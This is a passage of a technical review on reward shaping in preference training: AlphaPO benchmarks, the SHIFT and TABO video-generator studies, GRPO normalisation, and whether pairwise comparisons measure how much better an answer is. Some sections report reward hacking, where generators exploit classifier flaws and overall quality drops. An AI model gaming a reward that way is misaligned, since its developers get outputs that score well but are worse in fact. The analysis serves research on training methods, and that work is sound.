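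Gupta and colleagues trained instruction-tuned versions of Mistral 7B, Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B for one pass through the UltraFeedback prompts. They used the reward model PairRM to rank responses in some runs and ArmoRM in others. With the PairRM data, they report relative gains on AlpacaEval 2 of about 7% to 10% over SimPO and 15% to 50% over DPO for Mistral and Llama. The table gives win rates corrected for answer length.

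| Model and ranking | DPO | SimPO | AlphaPO | Relative gain over SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, PairRM | 22.0% | 29.7% | 33.0% | 11% |
| Llama 3 8B, PairRM | 39.2% | 42.1% | 45.4% | 8% |
| Llama 3 8B, ArmoRM | 47.2% | 51.7% | 53.0% | 3% |
| Gemma 2 9B, ArmoRM | 67.8% | 73.7% | 74.1% | 0.6% |

AlphaPO's 50% gain over DPO is an increase of 11 percentage points from a low base, and SimPO had already achieved nearly 8 of them. SimPO differs from DPO in its length normalisation, its margin and its reward, which doesn't use the starting policy, so only the comparison between AlphaPO and SimPO is evidence about the effect of the curve. AlphaPO beats SimPO by 3.3 points on each of the two PairRM runs. The reported standard deviation of the uncorrected win rates is about 1.4 points, so those gains are suggestive, but the two gains on ArmoRM data could easily be noise.

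On Arena-Hard, another benchmark of open-ended requests, AlphaPO beat SimPO by 0.2 points for Mistral and by 1.8 and 0.6 points for the two Llama runs, but trailed it by 1.3 points for Gemma. Gupta and colleagues attribute the weaker Gemma result to the judge's bias toward long answers, which Arena-Hard does not correct for.

Tuning also complicates the comparison with SimPO. Gupta and colleagues started from SimPO's best-known settings and then searched one setting at a time, which they say takes only a few rounds. They chose an α of 0.25 for Mistral and both Llama runs and 0.1 for Gemma. But they also raised the learning rate for Mistral from 5 × 10⁻⁷ to 7 × 10⁻⁷, nearly doubled the margin for Llama on PairRM data, and raised the learning rate slightly for Llama on ArmoRM data. Only the Gemma run differs from SimPO in α alone, and its gain was 0.4 points.

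Each method's score comes from its best run, which favours the method with more settings to search. A training run took only two to three hours on eight GPUs, so repeating the comparison with several random seeds would have been feasible.

The best evidence for the curve is that when Gupta and colleagues varied α, the win rate for all three models peaked at a small positive α and fell on either side. AlphaPO's KL divergence from the original model was also similar to SimPO's, so stronger training is unlikely to explain the gains. The advantage shrank, from 3.3 points to 2.4 on Llama, when the researchers trained both models further with SPPO, a method based on game theory.

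Related experiments suggest that the benefit depends on the task and that other changes can also improve on SimPO. *ξ-DPO* (2026), which redefines the margin between the two rewards, reports higher win rates than SimPO even after SimPO was carefully tuned over several rounds. *APO* (2025), which describes a different method with a similar family of divergences, trained a small Qwen model on mathematics problems with five algorithms. All five reached an average reward of about 0.6 to 0.7, and the choice of divergence made little difference. SimPO is not always a strong baseline, since it scored well below DPO in the comparison of 20 DPO variants on GSM8K.

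### A curve in probability is not a curve in quality

AlphaPO's reward measures how likely the policy is to write an answer, so two equally good answers can have very different rewards if one uses more predictable wording. Judgements of quality affect training only through the choice of the preferred answer in each pair.

The shape can even have the opposite meaning when translated into the terms of a utility function. AlphaPO assumes that gaps between its rewards, less the margin, predict preferences through the Bradley–Terry model, so its reward takes the place of the raw score. One can then ask how much a step in score raises an answer's probability per token in a policy that fits the data perfectly. At β = 1, the results are:

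- With the logarithmic reward, each extra point multiplies the probability by 2.7, which corresponds to a linear reward in standard RLHF.
- With the inverse-linear reward, going from −2 to −1 multiplies it by 1.5 and going from −1 to 0 multiplies it by 2. Further gains count for more.
- With the linear reward, going from −0.8 to −0.4 multiplies it by 3 and going from −0.4 to 0 multiplies it by 1.7. Further gains count for less.

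So when a reward is more sharply concave in probability than the logarithm, each extra point of score multiplies the probability by more than the last. At α = 0.25, the value chosen for Mistral and Llama, the same two one-point steps multiply the probability by 2.1 and then 2.4. Training for one epoch doesn't reach this idealised solution, so the calculation shows only which way the curve bends. Even so, AlphaPO's gains aren't evidence for a reward that flattens as answers improve.

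## Image and video generators: two studies with opposite findings

Two 2026 studies of training image and video generators on rewards seem to disagree about whether those rewards should saturate. *SHIFT* reports that a sigmoid reward stalled training, so it uses raw scores instead. Weng, Liang and colleagues (2026) found in *Generator-Aligned Reward Modeling with Target-Aware Bounded Optimization for Visual Generation* that a saturating reward gave a better balance between the intended effect and general video quality.

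SHIFT's reward models learn to tell real videos from generated ones. Weng and colleagues train theirs on real images and videos labelled as having or lacking an attribute, such as an oil-painting style. Neither study trains reward models on people's choices between two outputs, so the studies can show how a curve affects training, but not how much people value an improvement.

Unlike comparisons, the labels determine the zero point of each prompt's scores. Each reward model is a classifier, and its raw score, or logit, is the estimated log-odds that a video is real or that the attribute is present. Adding a constant to every score for one prompt would change these probabilities and make them fit the labels worse. Developers can therefore apply a curve without a reference answer for each prompt.

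### SHIFT: rewards stuck at the bottom of the sigmoid

SHIFT is meant for generators that turn a still image into a video. Fine-tuning them on real videos makes the frames look better, but the scenes barely move. SHIFT therefore rewards motion, using one classifier for pixel changes between neighbouring frames and another for the paths of points across the whole clip.

These generators are diffusion models, which produce a video by removing noise step by step. Training reduces their error in predicting the noise, and SHIFT's loss combines this error on generated videos with the same error on real ones. For generated videos, it multiplies the error by an advantage, which is the video's reward minus the average reward of the generated batch. This makes videos with above-average rewards more likely. For real videos, it uses the error unchanged, which keeps the generator's output realistic. In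 the main runs, the term for generated videos has a weight of only 0.01.

Suppose four generated videos have logits of −6, −5, −4 and −3. With raw logits as rewards, their advantages are −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5. A sigmoid turns the logits into 0.002, 0.007, 0.018 and 0.047, which shrinks the largest advantage about 50-fold, to 0.029. The loss is then mostly the anchor, which on its own amounts to ordinary fine-tuning. In SHIFT's tests, ordinary fine-tuning cut the motion score on VBench, a set of automated measures of video quality, from 85.9 to 76.1.

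Logits this low are realistic, because the classifiers learn to give generated videos low scores. In one of SHIFT's runs, the average logit on validation videos rose from −5.15 to −2.22. The sigmoid's slope at −5.15 is about 0.006, compared with 0.25 at its midpoint. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that training is extremely slow when rewards barely differ among the outputs a model is likely to produce, even if the reward model ranks them perfectly.

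SHIFT itself provides little evidence, because it describes the comparison between logits and sigmoid rewards without giving figures. A sigmoid reward with a much larger weight might not have stalled.

Raw logits also led to reward hacking. With only the first classifier and no other safeguards, VBench's motion score reached 91.0, but its appearance score fell to 81.6, from 83.7 for the original generator. The run where the average logit rose to −2.22 kept both classifiers frozen, and its overall VBench score dropped from 84.8 to 81.9 in two epochs. When *SHIFT* kept retraining the classifiers on the generator's latest videos, the overall score stayed between 84.6 and 84.8. *SHIFT* also clips advantages to between −10 and 10. So the raw logits worked alongside several other restraints, and the final gains were small, from 84.4 to 84.7 for a generator with 1.2 billion parameters and from 86.3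 to 86.4 for one with 5 billion.

### TABO: a target taken from real examples

Weng and colleagues call their reward Target-Aware Bounded Optimization (TABO). For a raw logit R, it is

u = −η · log(1 + exp((T − R)/η)),

where T is the target level and η sets the width of the bend. This equals η · log σ((R − T)/η), so TABO is the log-sigmoid curve with an adjustable position and width. Its slope is σ((T − R)/η), which is 0.5 at the target.

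To calibrate the curve, Weng and colleagues score real examples that have the attribute. They set T to the 75th percentile of these scores and η to half the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles, plus a tiny constant. If the two percentiles are 2 and 6, then T is 6 and η is 2. The slope is then 0.88 at a score of 2, 0.5 at 6 and 0.12 at 10.

η grows with the spread of the scores, so the slopes at the two percentiles are 0.88 and 0.5 for every attribute. The original log-sigmoid could not ensure this because its width was fixed. But T only measures how strongly real examples show the attribute according to the classifier, and people might prefer a weaker or stronger effect.

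In the main test, Weng and colleagues trained Wan2.1, a video generator with 14 billion parameters, to produce Japanese-style animation. They used VADER, a method from *Video Diffusion Alignment via Reward Gradients* (2024) that passes the reward's gradient back through the classifier into the generator. The slope of the reward curve multiplies this gradient, so a video that scores far above the target has almost no effect on training.

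| Measure | Original generator | Raw score | TABO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strength of the style (average percentile) | 59.3 | 69.5 | 68.7 |
| VBench (average of three measures) | 0.617 | 0.577 | 0.589 |
| VideoScore2 | 3.88 | 3.91 | 4.00 |
| Unrequested style on neutral prompts | 0 | 0.034 | 0.010 |

A separate classifier measured the style, and the VideoScore2 model rated visual quality, physical consistency and how well each video matched its prompt. TABO achieved nearly all of the gain in style that came from training on the raw score, with better quality and less of the style where it wasn't requested. Weng and colleagues also plot quality during training for two image styles. Quality declined late in training with the raw score but not with TABO.

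The video comparison probably makes TABO look better than it is. TABO's VBench figures match those of a run for which Weng and colleagues took the best value on each measure from six checkpoints. If the raw-score figures come from a single checkpoint, this selection could explain part of the 0.011 gap. About three-quarters of the gap comes from one measure, how much the videos move. TABO's slope is always below 1, so it trains the generator less strongly than the raw score does. Stopping the raw-score run earlier might have given a similar balance.

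### How GRPO can cancel the flattening

A curve that works with VADER may have almost no effect with GRPO, which *Flow-GRPO* (2025) adapts to image generators. In GRPO, the advantage of sample i is

Aᵢ = (uᵢ − mean(u)) / std(u),

where the mean and standard deviation are those of its group. Suppose all the samples in a group lie on a short, nearly straight stretch of the curve with slope a. Then, writing R̄ for the group's average score,

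u(Rᵢ) ≈ u(R̄) + a · (Rᵢ − R̄).

Subtracting the group's mean removes u(R̄). The standard deviation of the rewards is about a times that of the raw scores, so dividing by it removes a. The advantages are therefore about the same as those computed from the raw scores, whether the slope a is 0.9 or 0.01.

For example, on the curve with T = 6 and η = 2, four videos that score between 10.0 and 10.6 would be well past the target, where the slope is about 0.10.

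| Raw score | TABO reward | Reward minus group mean | GRPO advantage with TABO | GRPO advantage with raw scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10.0 | −0.254 | −0.032 | −1.38 | −1.34 |
| 10.2 | −0.231 | −0.010 | −0.41 | −0.45 |
| 10.4 | −0.210 | 0.011 | 0.49 | 0.45 |
| 10.6 | −0.191 | 0.030 | 1.30 | 1.34 |

The saturating curve shrinks the gaps between the videos' rewards about tenfold, but GRPO then restores them by dividing by a standard deviation of 0.023 instead of 0.224. As a result, the generator is pushed as hard to exceed the target as it was to reach it. Without this division, the reward's influence would weaken past the target, and a KL penalty, whose influence doesn't weaken, would normally outweigh it.

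*ViRA* (2026) gives the extreme case. If eleven of twelve samples have the same reward and the twelfth has a lower one, the twelfth's advantage is −3.32, however small the gap. In a group where half the answers are right and half are wrong, a wrong answer's advantage is only −1.

Where the reward curve is flat, tiny gaps between scores may be mostly noise. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Pref-GRPO*, find that image reward models often give nearly identical scores to similar images for the same prompt. They attribute reward hacking to the way GRPO magnifies these gaps, and they replace each image's score with the share of the other images in its group that it beats. *Rethinking Reward Signals in Video GRPO* (2025) similarly argues that when rewards have saturated on a family of prompts, updates become uninformative or follow noise.

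The cancellation is incomplete when a group's scores fall on both sides of the bend. For scores of 0, 4, 8 and 12 on the same curve, TABO narrows the gap between the advantages of the top two videos from 0.89 to 0.22. GRPO thus keeps differences in slope within a group but removes the group's average slope. This fits the small effect that Fu and colleagues found for PAR under GRPO.

### Fixed scaling

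Weng and colleagues avoid the problem with Target-Aware GRPO (TA-GRPO). It still subtracts the group's mean, but it divides by a constant that they estimate from sample outputs at the start of each training stage.

Suppose the researchers estimate the constant when the four videos score 0.0, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, well below the target. The standard deviation of the TABO rewards is then 0.21, and the advantages run from −1.34 to 1.34. If the generator improves within that stage until its videos score 10.0 to 10.6, dividing by the same 0.21 gives advantages from −0.15 to 0.14. This weakens the push on the generator about ninefold, as the curve was designed to do.

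A new estimate at the start of the next stage could bring the cancellation back if the generator were already on the flat part. TA-GRPO makes this less likely by raising the target in stages. The first target comes from what the original generator produces when asked for the style, and the last is the level calibrated on real examples.

Weng and colleagues compared TA-GRPO with Flow-GRPO on raw scores, using a 1.3-billion-parameter version of Wan2.1. Style strength rose from 67.2 with Flow-GRPO to 71.7 with TA-GRPO, while VideoScore2 fell from 3.95 to 3.94. The VBench average rose from 0.589 to 0.629. That whole gain came from more movement, as the scores for aesthetics and subject consistency fell slightly. On neutral prompts, the unrequested style fell from 0.143 to 0.063.

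These results are weak evidence about the curve itself, because TA-GRPO also changes the scaling, moves the target and reweights the noise-removal steps. A flattening reward should, if anything, restrain the style, as it did with VADER, so the stronger style probably comes from one of the other changes. TABO's curve still needs to be tested with GRPO's usual division to show how much the cancellation matters in practice.

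### Why both findings can hold

The main difference is that SHIFT's generated videos started on the lower flat part of a sigmoid, while TABO's reward has no lower flat part. For the four logits from −6 to −3, a TABO reward with a target of 0 and a width of 1 would give a largest advantage of 1.47, compared with 1.5 for raw logits and 0.029 for the sigmoid. SHIFT's finding is therefore evidence against a reward that is flat for poor samples, but it has no bearing on flattening the reward for very good ones.

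The position of the sigmoid mattered too. Its midpoint was the logit at which the classifier rates a video as equally likely to be real or generated, far above where generated videos scored. If the midpoint had been the generator's average of −4.5, as in PAR, which compares with the starting policy, the largest advantage would have been 0.32, eleven times higher. A fixed target works in TABO because Weng and colleagues freeze the reward model. SHIFT retrains its classifiers, so the meaning of a given logit changes during training and a developer would have to keep recalibrating the curve.

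*SHIFT* also leaves out the division by the standard deviation, for a reason unrelated to saturation: the division gives extra weight to prompts on which all samples score nearly alike. For answers that are either right or wrong, *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) gives the exact weight as 1/√(p(1 − p)), where p is the success rate. The weight is 2 when half the answers are right and about 10 when 99% are. *Power Reinforcement Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models with Super-Linear Advantage Shaping* (2026) also suggests subtracting only the mean, because the division can exaggerate advantages.

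Dividing by the standard deviation would have turned SHIFT's four sigmoid rewards into advantages of −0.92, −0.68, −0.04 and 1.64. Training would probably not have stalled, although it would have concentrated on the best video. Without the division, the sigmoid's flat lower part stopped SHIFT from learning. TA-GRPO replaces the division with a fixed scale, so TABO's flat upper part slows training, as Weng and colleagues wanted.

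Developers do not all normalise rewards in the same way, so a result for one reward curve may not carry over to another training setup. In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models via Velocity Matching* (2026), the video runs subtract each prompt's mean reward but divide by the standard deviation of the whole batch. With that method, a reward that has flattened on a few prompts still gives a weaker training signal on those prompts, but if it has flattened on all of them, the division restores the signal to full strength.

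## Whether comparisons show how much better an answer is

If people gain less from each further improvement in an answer, these diminishing returns would be a good reason to use a saturating reward. To check this, a developer has to know how much people gain. Comparisons mainly show how consistently people choose one answer over another, not how much more they gain from it.

### A spelling mistake and a medical error

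*Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) contrasts two improvements to an answer. One corrects an obvious spelling mistake, and the other replaces dangerous medical advice with accurate advice. Nearly everyone would choose the improved answer in both cases, so the Bradley–Terry model gives both pairs about the same score gap, although the second improvement matters far more.

A score gap is the size of an improvement divided by the noise in people's judgements of it. Suppose correct spelling is worth 0.1 units to a reader, with a noise scale of 0.02, and accurate medical advice is worth 100 units, with a noise scale of 20. Both ratios are 5, so people choose the better answer 99.3% of the time in both cases. The Bradley–Terry model assumes that judgements are equally noisy for every pair, so it treats an improvement that is easy to notice as a large one.

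Applying a curve to the score can't correct this. If the flawed answer is the reference in each pair, both improved answers have a centred score of 5, so any function of that score gives them the same reward.

Whitfill and Slocum prove that no training algorithm can always find the best model from data that say only which answer is better. Their proof uses two models, each better than the other on one of two prompts. Two developers agree which answer is better on each prompt but disagree about which prompt matters more. The developers' comparisons are identical, so any algorithm gives them the same model, which is the wrong model for one of them. Data on how often people choose each answer would add information, but only with an assumption about the noise in those choices.

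Comparisons thus do not determine the level or the scale of the scores for any prompt. With a linear reward, the unknown level does no harm, but the unknown scale does, because doubling the scores for one prompt has the same effect as halving λ for that prompt.

### The same choices under a different noise model

Even if judgements are equally noisy for every pair, the spacing of the scores depends on how the noise is distributed. The Bradley–Terry model assumes a logistic distribution, while Thurstone's model assumes a normal one. The table shows how many points each model adds to an answer's score for the same rise in its chance of beating the reference.

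| Rise in the chance of winning | Bradley–Terry | Thurstone |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.9 | 2.20 | 1.28 |
| 0.9 to 0.99 | 2.40 | 1.04 |
| 0.99 to 0.999 | 2.31 | 0.76 |
| 0.999 to 0.9999 | 2.30 | 0.63 |

The two models use different units, so only the pattern within each column matters. Each tenfold cut in the chance of losing adds about the same number of points under Bradley–Terry, but fewer points than the previous cut under Thurstone's model.

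Training on raw Thurstone scores also uses a linear reward, but that reward is a curve when plotted against Bradley–Terry scores. Above the reference, the curve steadily flattens and eventually grows only like the square root of the Bradley–Terry score. If we rescale the Thurstone scores so that the two rewards have the same slope at the reference, raising an answer's win probability against the reference from 0.99 to 0.999 multiplies its weight by 3.4 at λ = 1, compared with 10 under Bradley–Terry.

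The same choices can imply constant, diminishing or increasing returns, depending on the noise model assumed. With Cauchy noise, which has very heavy tails, raising the preference probability from 0.99 to 0.999 adds about ten times as many points to the score as raising it from 0.9 to 0.99. With uniform noise in the comparison, the score is the preference probability minus a constant, so even IPO's saturating reward would count as linear.

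In principle, data can help decide between the models. If A beats B 90% of the time and B beats C 90% of the time, Bradley–Terry predicts that A beats C 98.8% of the time and Thurstone's model predicts 99.5%. In 1,000 comparisons of A with C, A would lose about 12 times under the first model and five under the second. Preference datasets usually have one comparison per pair, so they provide very little evidence where the models disagree most. Even knowing the right model of the noise would not turn the scores into measures of how much better an answer is, because people might still judge some differences more consistently than others of the same size.

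### When annotators disagree

Reward models usually learn from the pooled choices of many people, which makes a score gap even harder to interpret. *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) examines what happens when people value the same answers differently.

In a version of their example, answer A is worth one unit more than answer B to 70% of people and ten units less to the other 30%. On average, A is worth 2.3 units less. If each person's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, the first group chooses A 73% of the time and the second almost never does. A then wins 51.2% of all comparisons, and a reward model fitted to them scores A 0.05 points above B. If the second group's loss were 1,000 units instead of ten, the choices would hardly change.

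This happens because each person's utility passes through a sigmoid before the choices are pooled. However bad A is for someone, they can at most choose B every time. A reward that is linear in the pooled score therefore already saturates in each annotator's utility.

Aouad and colleagues prove a more general version for a model in which utilities are linear in an answer's features and the feature differences follow a normal distribution. Standard fitting then weights people by the average variance of their choices. For a single pair, this variance is 0.25 for someone who chooses at random and about 0.01 for someone who chooses the same answer 99% of the time, so standard fitting gives less weight to people with clearer preferences.

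Their remedy, the Sign Estimator, changes the loss used to fit the reward model. The new loss approximates the number of recorded choices that the model ranks the wrong way round, using a smooth function that a computer can optimise. If people's utilities are spread symmetrically around the average, most people choose the answer with the higher average utility, and the estimator recovers the correct order. The utilities in the two groups above are not spread symmetrically. A still wins 51.2% of comparisons, so the Sign Estimator would also rank A first.

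Aouad and colleagues tested the Sign Estimator on 200 simulated people, each based on a real person's answers to about 500 survey questions. GPT-4o-mini estimated how likely each simulated person was to prefer each answer in 43,834 pairs. The estimator reduced the angle between the estimated and true average preferences from 63° to 41°, and disagreements about which answer was better fell from about 13% to 8%. But the "true" utilities came from the simulated people's choice probabilities, so the test still treats more consistent choices as stronger preferences.

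The estimator also doesn't determine the scale of the scores. With a linear reward, a developer can compensate by adjusting λ. But with a sigmoid reward, the scale determines how soon the curve flattens, so the developer would need to find the scale some other way.

### What the fitted scores describe

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, start from the recorded comparisons, without assuming that true scores exist. For a given prompt and pair, the data determine how often each answer is the recorded winner. The Bradley–Terry model can reproduce these frequencies exactly if winners and losers are independent draws from two sources. An answer's score is then

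r(x, y) = log(p₊(y|x) / p₋(y|x)),

where p₊ and p₋ are the probabilities of that answer among winners and among losers.

Under this formula, a score may have little to do with benefit. Suppose a developer takes the winning answers from a strong model and the losing ones from a weak model. An answer that the strong model writes 1% of the time and the weak model writes 0.01% of the time gets a score of log 100, or about 4.6. It would get the same score whether readers greatly valued the difference between the two models' answers or barely noticed it.

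When no set of scores fits the data exactly, training finds the Bradley–Terry model whose predictions are closest to the observed frequencies in KL divergence. Pukdee and colleagues prove that this fit weights each pair in proportion to how often it appears in the data. The choice of pairs therefore affects the scores. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, each 80% of the time. With equal numbers of comparisons, the fitted model puts A 0.97 points above B. If the preferences stay the same but the data contain ten times as many comparisons of A with C as of each other pair, that gap falls to 0.73.

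More data does not remove this kind of error. Pukdee and colleagues simulated preferences that the Bradley–Terry model could not fit. Increasing the number of comparisons from 128 to 131,072 reduced the average error in the predicted preference probabilities only from 10.2 to 6.6 percentage points. When the model could fit the preferences, the error fell from 6.9 to 2.8 points. PAR and the log-sigmoid reward treat the sigmoid of a score gap as a real preference probability, so these errors affect both.

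### Asking annotators for the strength of a preference

Developers can also ask annotators how much better the chosen answer is. Meta's annotators for *Llama 2* chose between "significantly better", "better", "slightly better" and "negligibly better / unsure". The developers then put a margin m in the reward model's loss:

−log σ(winner's score − loser's score − m).

The margin m was 3, 2, 1 and 0 for the four grades in one version, and a third as large in another. If the winner leads by 2 points, the ordinary loss is 0.13, but a margin of 3 raises it to 1.31, so training pushes the scores further apart. The margin improved accuracy on pairs with a clear difference, and the larger margin improved it more. According to Lambert, Meta dropped the margin for Llama 3 because the improvements diminished with scale, and graded preferences have not become standard.

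*HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) uses the grade as a weight instead, multiplying a pair's Bradley–Terry loss by 3, 2 or 1 to give a "scaled" loss. The weights affect the fitted gap mainly when judgements conflict. If one person finds A significantly better than B and another finds B slightly better than A, the weights are 3 and 1. The best fit for that pair alone is a 75% probability that A is preferred, which corresponds to a gap of 1.1 points.

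In both methods, developers decide in advance how much the grades differ. Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, instead learn thresholds that divide the range of score gaps into grades. The probability of a grade between thresholds a and b is

σ(b − s) − σ(a − s),

where s is the score gap between the two answers. For example, suppose "slightly better" covers the range from 0.5 to 1.5. If everyone finds a corrected answer slightly better, the best-fitting gap is 1, whereas the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss would keep pushing the gap towards infinity. This partly solves the spelling problem, because a small improvement can have a small gap even when everyone agrees about it.

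Afsharrad and colleagues compared the methods on two datasets with seven grades, using three base models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. They also tested soft labels, which turn each grade into a target probability. The table shows their results averaged over the six combinations of dataset and model. RewardBench and RM-Bench measure how often a reward model picks the better answer.

| Method | How it uses the grade | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
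|---|---|---|---|
| Soft labels | Sets a target probability | 73.8% | 59.9% |
| Margin | Sets a margin between the scores | 75.4% | 62.8% |
| Scaled loss | Sets the weight of the pair | 76.8% | 62.0% |
| Ordinal model with symmetric thresholds | Learns the thresholds | 78.5% | 63.8% |

The ordinal model's lead is uneven. It beat the best of the other three methods in seven of the 12 individual comparisons, with differences ranging from 4.1 points better to 3.9 points worse. The table has no ordinary Bradley–Terry model, so it does not show what the grades add. In a separate test with Llama trained on HelpSteer2, the ordinary model misranked 433 RewardBench pairs and the ordinal model misranked 282.

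These benchmarks only check the order of the answers, so a reward model with badly spaced scores could still do well on them. When Afsharrad and colleagues shifted some or all of the training labels by one grade, the RewardBench average stayed between 80.8% and 84.6%, compared with 84.3% for the original labels.

Predicting the grade itself is a more relevant test. On 448 held-out HelpSteer2 pairs, the ordinal model predicted the exact grade 29.7% of the time and came within one grade 72.5% of the time. The best figures for the other methods, with thresholds fitted afterwards, were 16.1% and 48.7%. But grades are only ordered categories, so even a model that predicted them perfectly would not show whether a significant improvement is worth three slight ones or 30.

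*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) describes a reward model that predicts a probability for each rating an answer could receive. The researchers also labelled answers as good, normal or bad, which could help a developer decide where a reward should flatten. Using these labels changed the average score on four benchmarks by between −0.3 and +0.7 points, depending on the size of the model. Like grades, the labels don't show how much better one category is than the next.

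### Willingness to pay

Money gives annotators a scale on which the size of a difference has meaning. Whitfill and Slocum showed five people more than 25,000 pairs of answers and asked how much they would pay to replace one answer in a pair with the other. The payments were hypothetical, and the question added about 6% to 10% to the time each pair took. The researchers divided each person's values by that person's standard deviation to make the values comparable across people.

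In one pair, a full explanation of data structures replaced a spreadsheet error message, and the improvement had a value of 6.34. In another, both answers explained the term "nuclear family" correctly, but one was more formal and informative, and the improvement had a value of only 0.13.

Whitfill and Slocum found that the values were more tightly clustered than a logistic distribution and had thinner tails. They take this as evidence against the Bradley–Terry model. This seems a weak test, because the model assumes logistic noise in judgements of a given pair and makes no assumption about how improvements vary across thousands of different pairs.

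Their training results are more informative. They modified DPO so that the gap between two implied rewards had to match the stated value of the improvement. In a small experiment, annotators chose between two models that differed on only three prompts. The modified method matched their choice in 90.3% of 401 cases, compared with 83.3% for DPO. In the 48 cases where the two methods disagreed, the modified method matched the annotators' choice 91.7% of the time and DPO 33.3%.

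With full-scale training on the collected data, the two methods ranked held-out pairs about equally well (51.6% and 51.1%). When each pair was weighted by its stated value, the modified method scored 56.7% and DPO scored 52.8%. The modified method did worse than DPO on differences of style (55.6% against 66.7%), which fits the aim of prioritizing larger improvements.

These experiments don't test whether benefits diminish. Each label gives the value of one improvement, and the method treats an improvement worth $5 as five times as good as one worth $1. If people gain less from improving an already good answer, the values they state for such improvements should already be lower. Applying a saturating curve to those values would then count the same effect twice.

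A direct test would use a poor, a good and an excellent answer to the same prompt, chosen so that the good answer beats the poor one as often as the excellent one beats the good one. Annotators would say how much they would pay to go from the poor answer to the good one, and from the good one to the excellent one. If they consistently valued the second improvement less, equal increases in the raw score would bring smaller benefits as the score rose.

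An annotator could also show how much better one answer is than another by choosing between the good answer for certain and a coin flip between the poor and excellent ones. Under standard expected-utility theory, someone who prefers the certain answer gains more from going from poor to good than from good to excellent. This inference is uncertain because, according to prospect theory, people may avoid the gamble out of fear of a loss. Whitfill and Slocum suggest choices between lotteries as future work.

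The researchers who proposed saturating rewards for language models did not rely on measurements of this kind. Where they give diminishing benefit to users as a reason, they are assuming that the benefit diminishes.

### A curve as protection against error

A saturating reward may still make sense even if every real improvement is worth the same, because the reward model's score is only an estimate of quality. A developer who wants the highest average quality should set the reward for each score to the average true quality of the answers that receive it. If high scores are less reliable than low ones, this average rises more slowly as the score increases.

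Suppose an answer's true quality equals its score, unless the answer exploits a flaw in the reward model, which makes its true quality zero. If 5% of answers with a score of 2 exploit such a flaw, along with 20% of those with a score of 4 and 50% of those with a score of 6, the average true qualities are 1.9, 3.2 and 3.0. The best reward would match these averages, so it would rise more slowly than the score from 2 to 4 and then fall slightly. A saturating reward would be closer to this than a linear one, although it would still reward the highest scores too much.

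However, errors justify a curve only if they become larger or more common at high scores. Fu and colleagues reported this pattern when their policy's win rate dropped once the estimated preference passed about 0.8. If true quality and error are instead independent and normally distributed with equal variance, the average true quality at any score is half that score, measured from the mean. The best reward is then a straight line with half the slope, which a developer can get by doubling λ.

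Afsharrad and colleagues found that an ordinary Bradley–Terry model can also score the worse answer much higher than the better one. In its mistakes on RewardBench, the gap averaged 3.8 points and reached as much as 20. At λ = 1, a gap of 20 points multiplies the odds of the worse answer by 485 million. The ordinal model's average gap was 0.5 points and its largest was below 2.5. Part of that improvement may only reflect the scale of the scores, because the ordinal model's training penalises large thresholds and so keeps all its scores small.

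*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) shows that RLHF can amplify errors when the learned reward differs from true quality. It also gives conditions under which developers should first train a predictor to be accurate and apply their preferences about outcomes afterwards. Its main proofs concern yes-or-no predictions, but the same approach would suit reward models. Developers would fit the scores without a protective curve, then choose a curve once they know where the scores fail.

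Ordinary comparisons can test this justification, but not the one based on diminishing benefit. Suppose the reward model predicts that people will prefer one group of answers to their references 95% of the time, but in new comparisons they do so only 80% of the time. The average centred score for that group should then be about 1.4 points instead of 2.9. Repeating the check at different scores would produce a curve from data, without assuming how much people value an improvement. The new comparisons would have to use answers from the current policy, because training can make a high score less reliable than it was at the start.
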